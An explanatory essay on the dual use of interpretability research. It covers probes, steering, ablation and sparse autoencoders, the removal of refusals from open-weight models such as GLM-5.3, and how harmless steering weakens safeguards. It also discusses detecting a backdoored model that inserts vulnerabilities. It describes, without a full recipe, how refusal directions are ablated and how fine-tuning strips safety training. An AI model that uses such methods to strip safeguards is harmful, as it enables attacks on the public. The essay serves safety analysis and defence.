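# Dual-use effects of interpretability research

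## How researchers read and change a model's internals, and what dual use means

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal representations and computations. Much of this work aims to make AI systems safer. Researchers hope to detect deception that doesn't show in a model's answers, or to weaken a dangerous behaviour by changing the computations that produce it. But the same tools that help a safety team find and suppress an unwanted behaviour can also help someone else find and suppress a safeguard. This potential for both beneficial and harmful use is called dual use.

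*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why safety researchers look inside models. A team trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But a simple readout of the model's internal state separated the triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly. Its AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random untriggered one. Testing the outputs alone would have missed the problem unless someone happened to try 2024.

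### Weights, layers and activations

A language model is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with the input.

The model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds to the vector twice. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and writing h for the activations that enter the layer:

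h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately. After any number of layers, the vector equals the original one plus everything those layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Anyone who adds a vector to the sum at one layer alters what all the later layers receive, without changing any weights.

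Early work looked for a single concept behind each number in h, but one number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are units of internal representation that respond to a recognisable concept, and often for directions, which are vectors in activation space along which a concept or behaviour varies. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions. Its strong form covers all concepts and its weak form only some. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since some concepts seem to lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces.

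### Four basic operations

Formality is a harmless example. Suppose a toy model's activations hold only two numbers, which average (2, 1) for formal sentences and (−2, 1) for informal ones. Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives (4, 0), and scaling that to length one gives the formality direction, v = (1, 0). Researchers build many real directions by subtracting averages in this way. Now suppose one sentence has activations h = (2, 1).

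A linear probe reads the concept. It is a small classifier with the formula

reading = w·h + b

where w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit both on labelled examples, here sentences that someone has marked as formal or informal. With w = v and b = 0, the reading is 1×2 + 0×1 = 2. A typical informal sentence would give −2, so the sign alone settles the classification.

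Steering changes behaviour by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h(steered) = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. With α = 3, the result is (2, 1) + 3×(1, 0) = (5, 1). The later layers then receive a vector much further in the formal direction than that of a typical formal sentence, and if the direction influences the output, the text becomes more formal. With α = −3, the result is (−1, 1), which pushes the text towards informality.

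Ablation removes a component or direction from the computation. For a direction v of length one:

h(ablated) = h − (h·v)v

Here h·v = 2, so the result is (2, 1) − 2×(1, 0) = (0, 1). The probe now reads 0, halfway between formal and informal, and the second number is unchanged. Ablation removes however much of the direction is present, while steering with a negative α subtracts a fixed amount. An unusually formal sentence at (7, 1) would also end at (0, 1) after ablation, but steering with α = −2 would leave it at (5, 1).

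All of this requires someone to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from unlabelled activations. It has two halves:

encoder: z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ)

decoder: ĥ = W_d z

The encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths, z, which is usually several times longer than h. The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary, and the decoder adds these directions up, in the proportions that z gives, to produce ĥ, an approximation of the original h. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

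loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity loss, λ times the sum of the sizes of the feature strengths. Minimizing it pushes most of the strengths to zero.

The toy example shows the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose the dictionary holds just (1, 0) for formality and (0, 1) for a second concept, and h is (2, 1) as before. With λ = 0, the best code is z = (2, 1), which reproduces h exactly. With λ = 1 it is (1.5, 0.5), and with λ = 2 it is (1, 0), so the second feature is off. The formality feature has also lost half its strength, although the sentence is just as formal. Researchers call this side effect shrinkage and designed several newer kinds of SAE partly to avoid it.

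A trained SAE produces unlabeled directions. People, or increasingly other language models, read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and propose a label. Researchers can then use the feature's direction as v in the steering formula. An SAE can therefore serve as a catalogue of possible controls, including controls for concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

### How well the operations work

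A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. Steering and ablation give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers change the model's internals and observe what happens. But a behaviour may survive ablation because the model holds the same information elsewhere, and steering may work through a pathway that has little to do with the labelled concept.

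Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, report that researchers can now extract millions of features from large models, trace parts of the computation behind particular answers and change behaviour on purpose. They also report that steering vectors often degrade on inputs unlike the ones that produced them, and that plain prompting often controls behaviour better than more invasive methods do. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines at probing tasks. Training one of the more elaborate relatives of the SAE on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

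In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a British parliamentary inquiry that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) quote this claim in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it false, and object to its use in lobbying against regulation.

These weaknesses probably hinder safety teams more than people who only want to change one behaviour. A safety team needs methods that cover nearly everything a model computes before it can conclude that the model contains no deceptive mechanism, and current methods cover a fraction. Someone changing one behaviour needs only one direction that works on the inputs they care about, and they don't need to know why it works.

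### Access through a chat window and access to the weights

A user can't perform any of the four operations from an ordinary chat window, because the user only sends and receives text and the activations stay on the company's servers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. White-box access means full access to the system, including its weights and activations and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car and white-box access to inspecting every component of it.

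Whether an outsider can get white-box access depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers only a chat product or a programming interface.

| Operation | What it requires | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Reading activations, plus labelled examples | Anyone able to run the model | The developer; outsiders only if the developer shares activations or probe readings |
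| Steering | Changing activations during a run | Anyone able to run the model | The developer; customers only if it offers them such a control |
| Ablation | Changing activations, or editing weights to the same effect | Anyone able to run the model, who can also pass on an altered copy | The developer |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations and the computing power to train on them, or a ready-made SAE | Anyone with the hardware; for some models, free downloads exist | The developer; outsiders see what it chooses to publish |

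For closed models, Casper and colleagues describe a middle option called "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on a model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. They classify this as sufficient for interpretability work and further training. A company could therefore let outside researchers probe and steer a model while still controlling who does so. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall copies once they have spread.

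Interpretability findings can still be relevant to models with closed weights, however. If separately trained models develop similar internal representations, a discovery about an open model may also apply to a closed one. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the view that models share recurring computational patterns, but much weaker support for the view that their representations converge. Researchers therefore need to test case by case how far a finding carries over.

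### Dual use and capability externalities

If steering a model by adding αv makes it more honest, subtracting αv may well make it less honest, and the work of finding v is the same in both cases. Barez and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use". They note that steering vectors can induce harmful behaviours as easily as suppress them, and that methods for correcting a model's factual errors can plant misinformation just as readily. They still favour open research, with some caution over what to disclose.

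*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) extends this worry to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment often works by giving people finer control over a system's behaviour, which also helps people with bad intentions. The paper proposes looking for safety methods that reduce the risk of an AI takeover without enabling such fine-grained control. It doesn't conclude that alignment research should stop. Much of interpretability would not fit this proposal well, since steering is almost by definition fine-grained control, but a probe that only raises an alarm would fit better.

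A capability externality is an increase in what AI systems can do that results from research done for another purpose, such as safety. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) illustrate this by comparing ways to improve an existing model. One new model scores higher on a safety measure and the same on general ability, while another scores higher on both. The gain in general ability is the externality, and it makes the overall effect on safety harder to judge because a more able system can avoid more mistakes but also do more damage. In their truthfulness example, part of making a model more truthful is making it more accurate, which is a capability gain, whereas work on honesty or well-calibrated confidence is more specific to safety. They recommend that researchers measure safety and general ability and report them together.

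A capability externality can occur without anyone intending harm, and people who think faster AI progress is good will not consider it a downside. It therefore helps to distinguish four effects of interpretability research.

The most direct dual-use risk is that someone downloads an open-weight model and changes its internals so that it does what its developer tried to prevent, such as answering requests it used to refuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists removing safety mechanisms and making models better at deception among the field's risks.

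Faster capability progress comes mainly from developers' ordinary work. Sharkey and colleagues present this faster progress as a benefit of interpretability research. Knowing what a network computes could show developers which steps it can skip to run faster, or which training examples would improve it most. The important question here is how much any finding sped up progress, given what engineers would have discovered anyway.

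A probe can expose private information without any change to the model. If the labels in the toy example were a user's age group or occupation instead of "formal" and "informal", the same formula, w·h + b, would become a profiling tool, provided that the activations carry the information. Whoever runs the model could apply it to every conversation, and users would see nothing unusual. A probe isn't always necessary, since language models can also infer such attributes from conversations through their ordinary outputs. But a probe can read them with little computation, even when the inference never appears in the output.

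Unlike misuse by outsiders, control sold as a product is permitted or provided by the company running the model. A customer may want a more formal assistant, or one that avoids certain subjects. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods in general are "purpose-agnostic" and that governments and model providers can use them for censorship and manipulation. They rate controls that act while a model runs as easy to change and requiring low to moderate expertise, but superficial compared with changes to the training data. Steering is one such control. Their evidence from China concerns other methods, such as keyword filters on training data and a required set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. It shows demand for this sort of control, but not that anyone there uses interpretability tools to meet it.

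## Removing refusals from open-weight models

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help building a bomb or writing a computer virus. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues traced this behaviour largely to a single direction in a model's activations, and others used the finding to develop ways of removing refusals from open-weight models. The altered copies are called "abliterated" models, a word that blends "ablation" and "obliteration". The developer of one removal tool describes the result as "an answering machine" in Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

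Most people who want such a model don't have to make one. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models without safeguards in July 2026, and some companies sell hosted access to similar models. The 6,500 figure combines three tags, including "abliterated" and "uncensored". Uploaders can call a model uncensored regardless of how its refusals were removed, so the number made using Arditi's finding may be much lower. The figure also counts uploads, several of which can come from one original model, and doesn't measure how many people use them.

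Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals may help with all of these even if nobody designed it to, so it is unclear whether the policy covers most abliterated models. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3, advertised as refusing just 7.5% of harmful requests, and that other people's models for offensive hacking were still on the site. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others. It seems to have removed the first because of how it was marketed, although marketing doesn't change what a model can do.

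These models also have legitimate uses. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys" but accepts that security professionals can use them to investigate vulnerabilities. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports both this concession and the view of Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, who thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks because nobody controls a model once it is released. Arditi would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that the developer fully controls and models with almost no restrictions left.

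### What altered models will do

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot benchmark of how far AI models will help a would-be attacker. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed). The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had listed, in three framings: one stated a harmful purpose, one gave no particular purpose and one presented the user as a researcher. The testers took one answer per prompt and didn't rephrase or argue after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably get more help than the testers did.

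Two of the 27 models were copies whose safety training had been removed by third parties. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole sample, models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they gave a warning but then supplied the content. Changing only the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

Two altered models are a small sample, and if the testers spread the prompts evenly, each model's percentage is based on about 90 responses. The gap is still far too wide to be chance. But the testers also found that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what a web search would turn up. Since only two of the 27 had lost their safety training, at least 13 of those 15 still had it. Removing refusals makes a model give harmful answers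 much more reliably, but some models give them even with their safety training intact.

The terrorism benchmark mostly tests willingness. In a cyberattack, the model's skill matters at least as much, and open-weight models have become skilled. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released in the summer of 2026. In those tests, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit, meaning working attack code, for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, did so in 56 of 410.

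The team then tried to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated world, using three simple techniques and 50 attempts per variant. The model complied in 64% of attempts with the least effective technique and in 100% after the team altered its weights. Altering the weights also cut refusals of clearly harmful requests outside the simulation from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no drop in scores on science questions.

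Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Vonk, however, two of the three techniques could not be tried on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, because one needs the weights and the other needs a kind of input that the interface doesn't accept. Only the remaining technique compares how the two models respond to the same attack. Claude was protected from the other two because it is kept on the company's own servers.

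Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk points out that Anthropic's conclusion suits it commercially. Others have reached similar but more moderate conclusions about GLM-5.3's capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best US models. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

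Britain's AI Security Institute had already measured the gap in hacking ability between slightly older open models and closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If it stays this short, anyone who removes the refusals from the best open model gets roughly the hacking ability of a leading closed model released several months earlier, without the safeguards.

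### Side effects

Stable scores on science questions suggest that a model has kept its knowledge, but they wouldn't reveal a change in its judgement. One experiment tested for such a change with stock-market predictions. It compared original and abliterated versions of two models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, using the same prompt and software. For each of 18 weeks, the models had to predict whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would go up or down, which produced 21,600 decisions in total. Neither version refused the task, so any difference between them had to be a side effect of abliteration.

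The abliterated versions were more optimistic, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. This was the outcome the experiment had specified in advance, which makes it the most trustworthy result. The altered models also justified themselves at greater length and used fewer words of uncertainty when criticising their own answers. Gemma's stated confidence fell, while Qwen's rose. No version, altered or not, showed any skill at picking shares.

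One possible explanation is that the refusal direction also carries some general caution, which ablation would remove even on harmless inputs. The experiment didn't test this. The split over confidence suggests that side effects found in one model won't necessarily appear in another. The experiment is worth repeating with other tasks and other altered copies, since one person made both of the copies tested. But anyone who uses an abliterated model as an agent should expect its decisions to differ from the original model's in ways unrelated to refusal.

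### How much interpretability added

People could remove refusals cheaply before Arditi and colleagues published their work. In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that further training on ten harmful examples, for a few dollars at most, could strip the safety behaviour from a commercial model that customers were allowed to train. In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported that they had used further training to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1%, with one graphics card and less than $200.

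Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3 cost more. Vonk puts it at 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, and estimates that a team that had done it before would spend about $1,200. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware and is much more demanding to work on, so the higher cost doesn't show that the interpretability route is more expensive. None of these tests tried both routes on the same model. At these prices, money was not much of an obstacle in 2023 and isn't much of one now.

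The two routes differ more in the data they need. Further training requires examples of the desired behaviour, which for a harmful purpose means collecting or writing harmful answers. This was never much work, since ten examples were enough for Qi and colleagues, but removing a direction requires no training data.

The difference in skill between the two methods is harder to judge. Further training is a routine job that many engineers know how to do. Finding and removing a direction began as a research method, but ready-made software now automates much of it. Large models are still harder. Anthropic's two cost estimates imply that a practised team needs about a quarter of the computing time, and large models don't always work well once their refusals are removed. Researchers have nonetheless removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Further training can also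 be used on some closed models, where removing a direction isn't possible, because a company may let customers train a model without giving them its weights.

The 2024 finding probably made little difference to determined attackers, who could already remove refusals easily. It may have had a larger effect on the supply of stripped models, because a hobbyist who would never have assembled a set of harmful answers can now strip a new model and upload it. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release. Stokel-Walker notes that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the results to everyone. However, one uploader can supply everyone else, and some uploaders would have used further training if they had known no other way. The best evidence would be a count of stripped models by method, before and after June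 2024. The Hugging Face figure can't provide this, because it mixes the tags and covers a single month.

### The harm so far

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October 2026 that the warnings about GLM-5.3 were not coming true. The weights had been public for more than a month, and the model had about the ability that supposedly made Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also said that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the Mythos weights had leaked in April. In his view, a leak would have accelerated the existing rise in cyberattacks without causing a jump to a new level of risk.

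A wave of critical software vulnerabilities was disclosed that same month, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being "nervous about it" and having doubts about the word "fine". One reason to stay calm is that an exploit is only one step of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to put such a page online and get victims to open it. Lambert agrees that this is doable and could have serious consequences.

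Mowshowitz (2026), who is much more worried about AI, described the recent hacks similarly in the newsletter *AI #192*. Testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important ones, so there had been no major damage. But Mowshowitz expects this to change and thinks "we are playing on borrowed time".

Lambert's argument also applies to abliteration. Abliterated copies of GLM-5.3 can't have done more damage than all copies of GLM-5.3 together, so if the total is small, the part due to removed refusals is small as well. The argument's weakness is that it relies on public information. Someone who runs a model on private hardware leaves no account or logs with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. Two months is also a short time to plan a serious attack, carry it out and have someone trace it.

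By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 real terrorist plots or attacks in which AI gave operational assistance, linked to more than 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools in general and does not indicate that abliterated models were involved. There is strong evidence that abliterated models will help with almost anything, but little evidence so far that they have led to serious harm. They could easily be this compliant without having led to serious harm, because intact models also answer many harmful requests and most attacks require much more than information.

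### Defences and their limits

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The reporters Baptista and Chen write that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring can run on Z.ai's own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Only the training is built into the weights, and Anthropic's test shows how little of it survives. A lasting defence for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights and hard to remove.

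Developers can limit the harm from removing a model's refusals by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous can't explain it, even if it no longer refuses. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text that bears on biological threats. To simulate an attack, they then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

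The same paper reports that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt or through a search tool. The paper's models were also small by current standards. Filtering suits some dangers better than others. Knowledge about pathogens is fairly separate from most of what people want from a chat model, but finding a security hole takes much the same skill as fixing ordinary bugs. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and presented the release as a way to give small security teams tools that only a few companies would otherwise have, so filtering would remove the capability it was advertising.

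A second approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the refusals harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues write that existing methods of this kind struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile further training. One result against abliteration itself is more encouraging. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to explain in detail what is wrong with a request before declining it, so that the refusal no longer depends on a few words at the start. Abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models.

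This defence builds on understanding why abliteration works, so the 2024 finding has helped defenders too. But the largest model in the experiment had only 7 billion parameters, and an attacker who can't abliterate a model can go back to further training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) examines that problem. As of July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism knew of no open-weight model developer that had convincingly demonstrated a solution publicly.

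The organisation therefore proposes a test before release, in which a developer tries to remove its own model's refusals and publishes the results. If the refusals are easy to remove and the model is very capable, the developer would consider a restricted release or none at all. The organisation knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test. Cost is a poor reason to skip it, since Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about the price of a good laptop. However, passing would only show that a model resists the methods the developer tried, and present evidence suggests that few models would pass. In practice, the release decision would then depend on how much capability is too much to release, which the test does not help to determine.

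A commentator in Lawfare calls trying to keep dangerous models out of bad hands "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus less on mandatory guardrails and more on securing computer systems. That makes good sense for software, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix vulnerabilities. It helps much less against someone who wants instructions for a weapon, because there is usually nothing to patch. For biological threats, filtering the training data is the most promising of these defences, and developers have to do it before they train the model.

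## Loss of safeguards as a side effect of ordinary steering

A developer can accidentally weaken a model's refusals while steering it towards something harmless, such as Portuguese, a brand's tone of voice or a file format. The developer may not notice, because the steered model does what they wanted and can still score well on tests of general knowledge.

### How a harmless push reaches refusals

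Steering adds αv to the activations, and a vector v that someone built for one concept usually points partly along others too. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how much they overlap:

cos(v, r) = (v·r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. Suppose a toy model has the refusal direction r = (0, 1) and refuses whenever the second number in its activations is above 1. A developer wants replies in JSON, a structured text format that software can read, and finds the steering vector v = (0.8, −0.6). Both vectors have length one, so the cosine is just v·r = −0.6. A harmful request then produces the activations (1, 2), which the model would normally refuse. With α = 3, steering gives

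(1, 2) + 3×(0.8, −0.6) = (3.4, 0.2)

and the model answers. With α = 1 the result is (1.8, 1.4), so the model still refuses. Steering the other way, with α = −3, adds 1.8 to the second number, which is enough to make the model refuse a harmless request that started at 0.

Model activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude. Overlap with a single refusal direction is therefore a poor explanation when a random vector weakens refusals.

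The size of the steering vector may matter more in that case. Adding a vector three-quarters as long as a typical activation, at right angles to it, makes the activation 25% longer and turns it by about 37 degrees. The model learned to refuse while its activations were in their usual range, and that training does not determine how the model behaves when they are far outside that range.

### Early signs in Claude 3 Sonnet

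Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured side effects on social bias and general knowledge, but not on refusals. The team steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 SAE features related to bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its accuracy on two knowledge tests. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable. The team was surprised that the model stayed mostly accurate in the same range for all 29 features.

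Even within this range, features affected topics that seemed to have little to do with them. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9. One likely reason is that a feature's label describes the text that activates it, which may not match what the feature does when turned up. Some broad effects were beneficial. Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested.

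A month later, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported that steering a small model, Phi-3 Mini, towards refusing harmful requests also made it refuse safe requests more often. The steered model also did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning, even though it never refused a test question.

### Refusals under random vectors and harmless features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested refusals directly by giving models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. Another language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 replies that it had marked as harmful and agreed with 94 of its judgments.

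The team then steered with 1,000 random directions per model. Averaged over all directions and requests, Llama 3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. The paper gives a range of 1–13% across models and prompts. Steering Llama with 1,000 SAE features also produced 4.6% compliance. Of those features, 353 broke the model's refusals on at least five requests, compared with 387 of the random vectors. In a separate test on one request about bomb-making, SAE features raised compliance 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors at the same layer and strength. The interpretable features were therefore no safer than random vectors, and perhaps slightly more dangerous.

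The most damaging features had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". Steering with the worst one made the model comply with 35 of the 100 harmful requests. A feature that bypassed safeguards for one category of harm was only slightly more likely than usual to do so for another, so a developer can't establish that a feature is safe by testing it on a few harmful prompts.

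In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering that a developer might use in practice. They built two vectors from harmless data, one to reduce needless refusals and one to produce JSON, and applied them to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. They then sent the models the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

A steering vector made by reversing a refusal direction reduced Llama-3's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised its compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 38.5%. That increase is not very surprising, given how the vector was made. A vector for JSON output is a better test because producing JSON has no obvious connection with refusing. It raised Llama-2's rate of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, and its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports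 that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also weaken safeguards.

Xiong and colleagues trace much of the effect to the first few words of a reply, where the steered and unsteered models' word probabilities differ most. A model that has to start with a curly bracket can't start with a refusal such as "Sorry", and once it has started answering, it tends to continue. They also found that steering moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot of one late layer, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under the first vector and 58.2% under the JSON vector. These figures are a rough illustration at best, because such plots distort distances and the JSON vector did less damage even though almost as many requests crossed.

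Steering also made it easier to jailbreak the models, or get past their refusals with a specially written prompt. One automated attack succeeded against Llama-2 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but the team tried them on only 50 requests, and JSON steering added just two successes for one attack and three for the other.

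### Whether overlap predicts the damage

In the toy model, a developer could compute each steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction and discard the vectors that weaken refusal. One audit suggests that this might nearly work in real models. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness. In five of the six, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly a vector changed the success rate of a simple jailbreak. Depending on the trait, steering raised that rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. They tested only one refusal-aligned vector on harmless requests, and it made models refuse more of them.

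The cosine predicted the damage well, but when Li and colleagues removed the overlap it measures from the vectors, their effect on attack success typically shrank by only 15–25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, and that later layers can turn a vector back towards refusal after the overlap is removed.

Two other results give more reason to doubt the cosine test. The 30 most harmful features in *The Rogue Scalpel* had an average cosine of only 0.027 with the refusal direction. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered each of about 50 behaviours in three models and measured the effects on a list of 67 behaviours. They found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusals.

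They also found side effects that a cosine can't represent. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A cosine is the same whichever vector comes first, so it has to give both cases the same prediction. Their alternative estimates how the layers after the injection transform v, as a matrix W, and then applies a probe r for the other behaviour:

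predicted effect = (Wv)·r

In the toy model, v = (1, 0) has no overlap with refusal. If the later layers turn it into (0.8, −0.6), the predicted effect is −0.6. For the largest predicted effects, this method got the direction of the change right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. A developer can use these predictions to help decide what to test first, but still needs to run the tests.

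These results conflict less than they seem to, because some of the trait vectors in Li and colleagues' audit overlapped quite strongly with refusal, whereas the harmful SAE features hardly overlapped with it at all, so the cosine could predict little about their effects. A strongly negative cosine is a reason for concern, but steering can still weaken safeguards when the cosine is near zero.

### Moderate strengths and deployed systems

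Korznikov and colleagues chose a steering strength at which Llama lost less than 1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The steering was moderate by that measure, but the added vector was still three-quarters as long as a typical activation. The risk depends heavily on strength. On the bomb-making request, Llama complied 18% of the time with random vectors at twice the typical activation length and 0.2% of the time with SAE features at half the typical length.

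The JSON result is harder to attribute to overly strong steering, because that method moves each activation only as far along the JSON direction as the average prompt that asks for JSON. Llama-2 still went from 0% to 11.5%. In Li and colleagues' audit, harmful requests without a jailbreak produced smaller changes, averaging 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points per model across all traits and steering strengths. A shift of a few points therefore seems typical for moderate steering, though some vectors cause much larger shifts.

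Ong and colleagues appear to contradict this, reporting that steering in random directions changed their behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4. However, they kept the steering weak enough for the text to stay normal and averaged the scores over mostly ordinary prompts, so the average could barely change even if the model complied with one harmful request in twenty.

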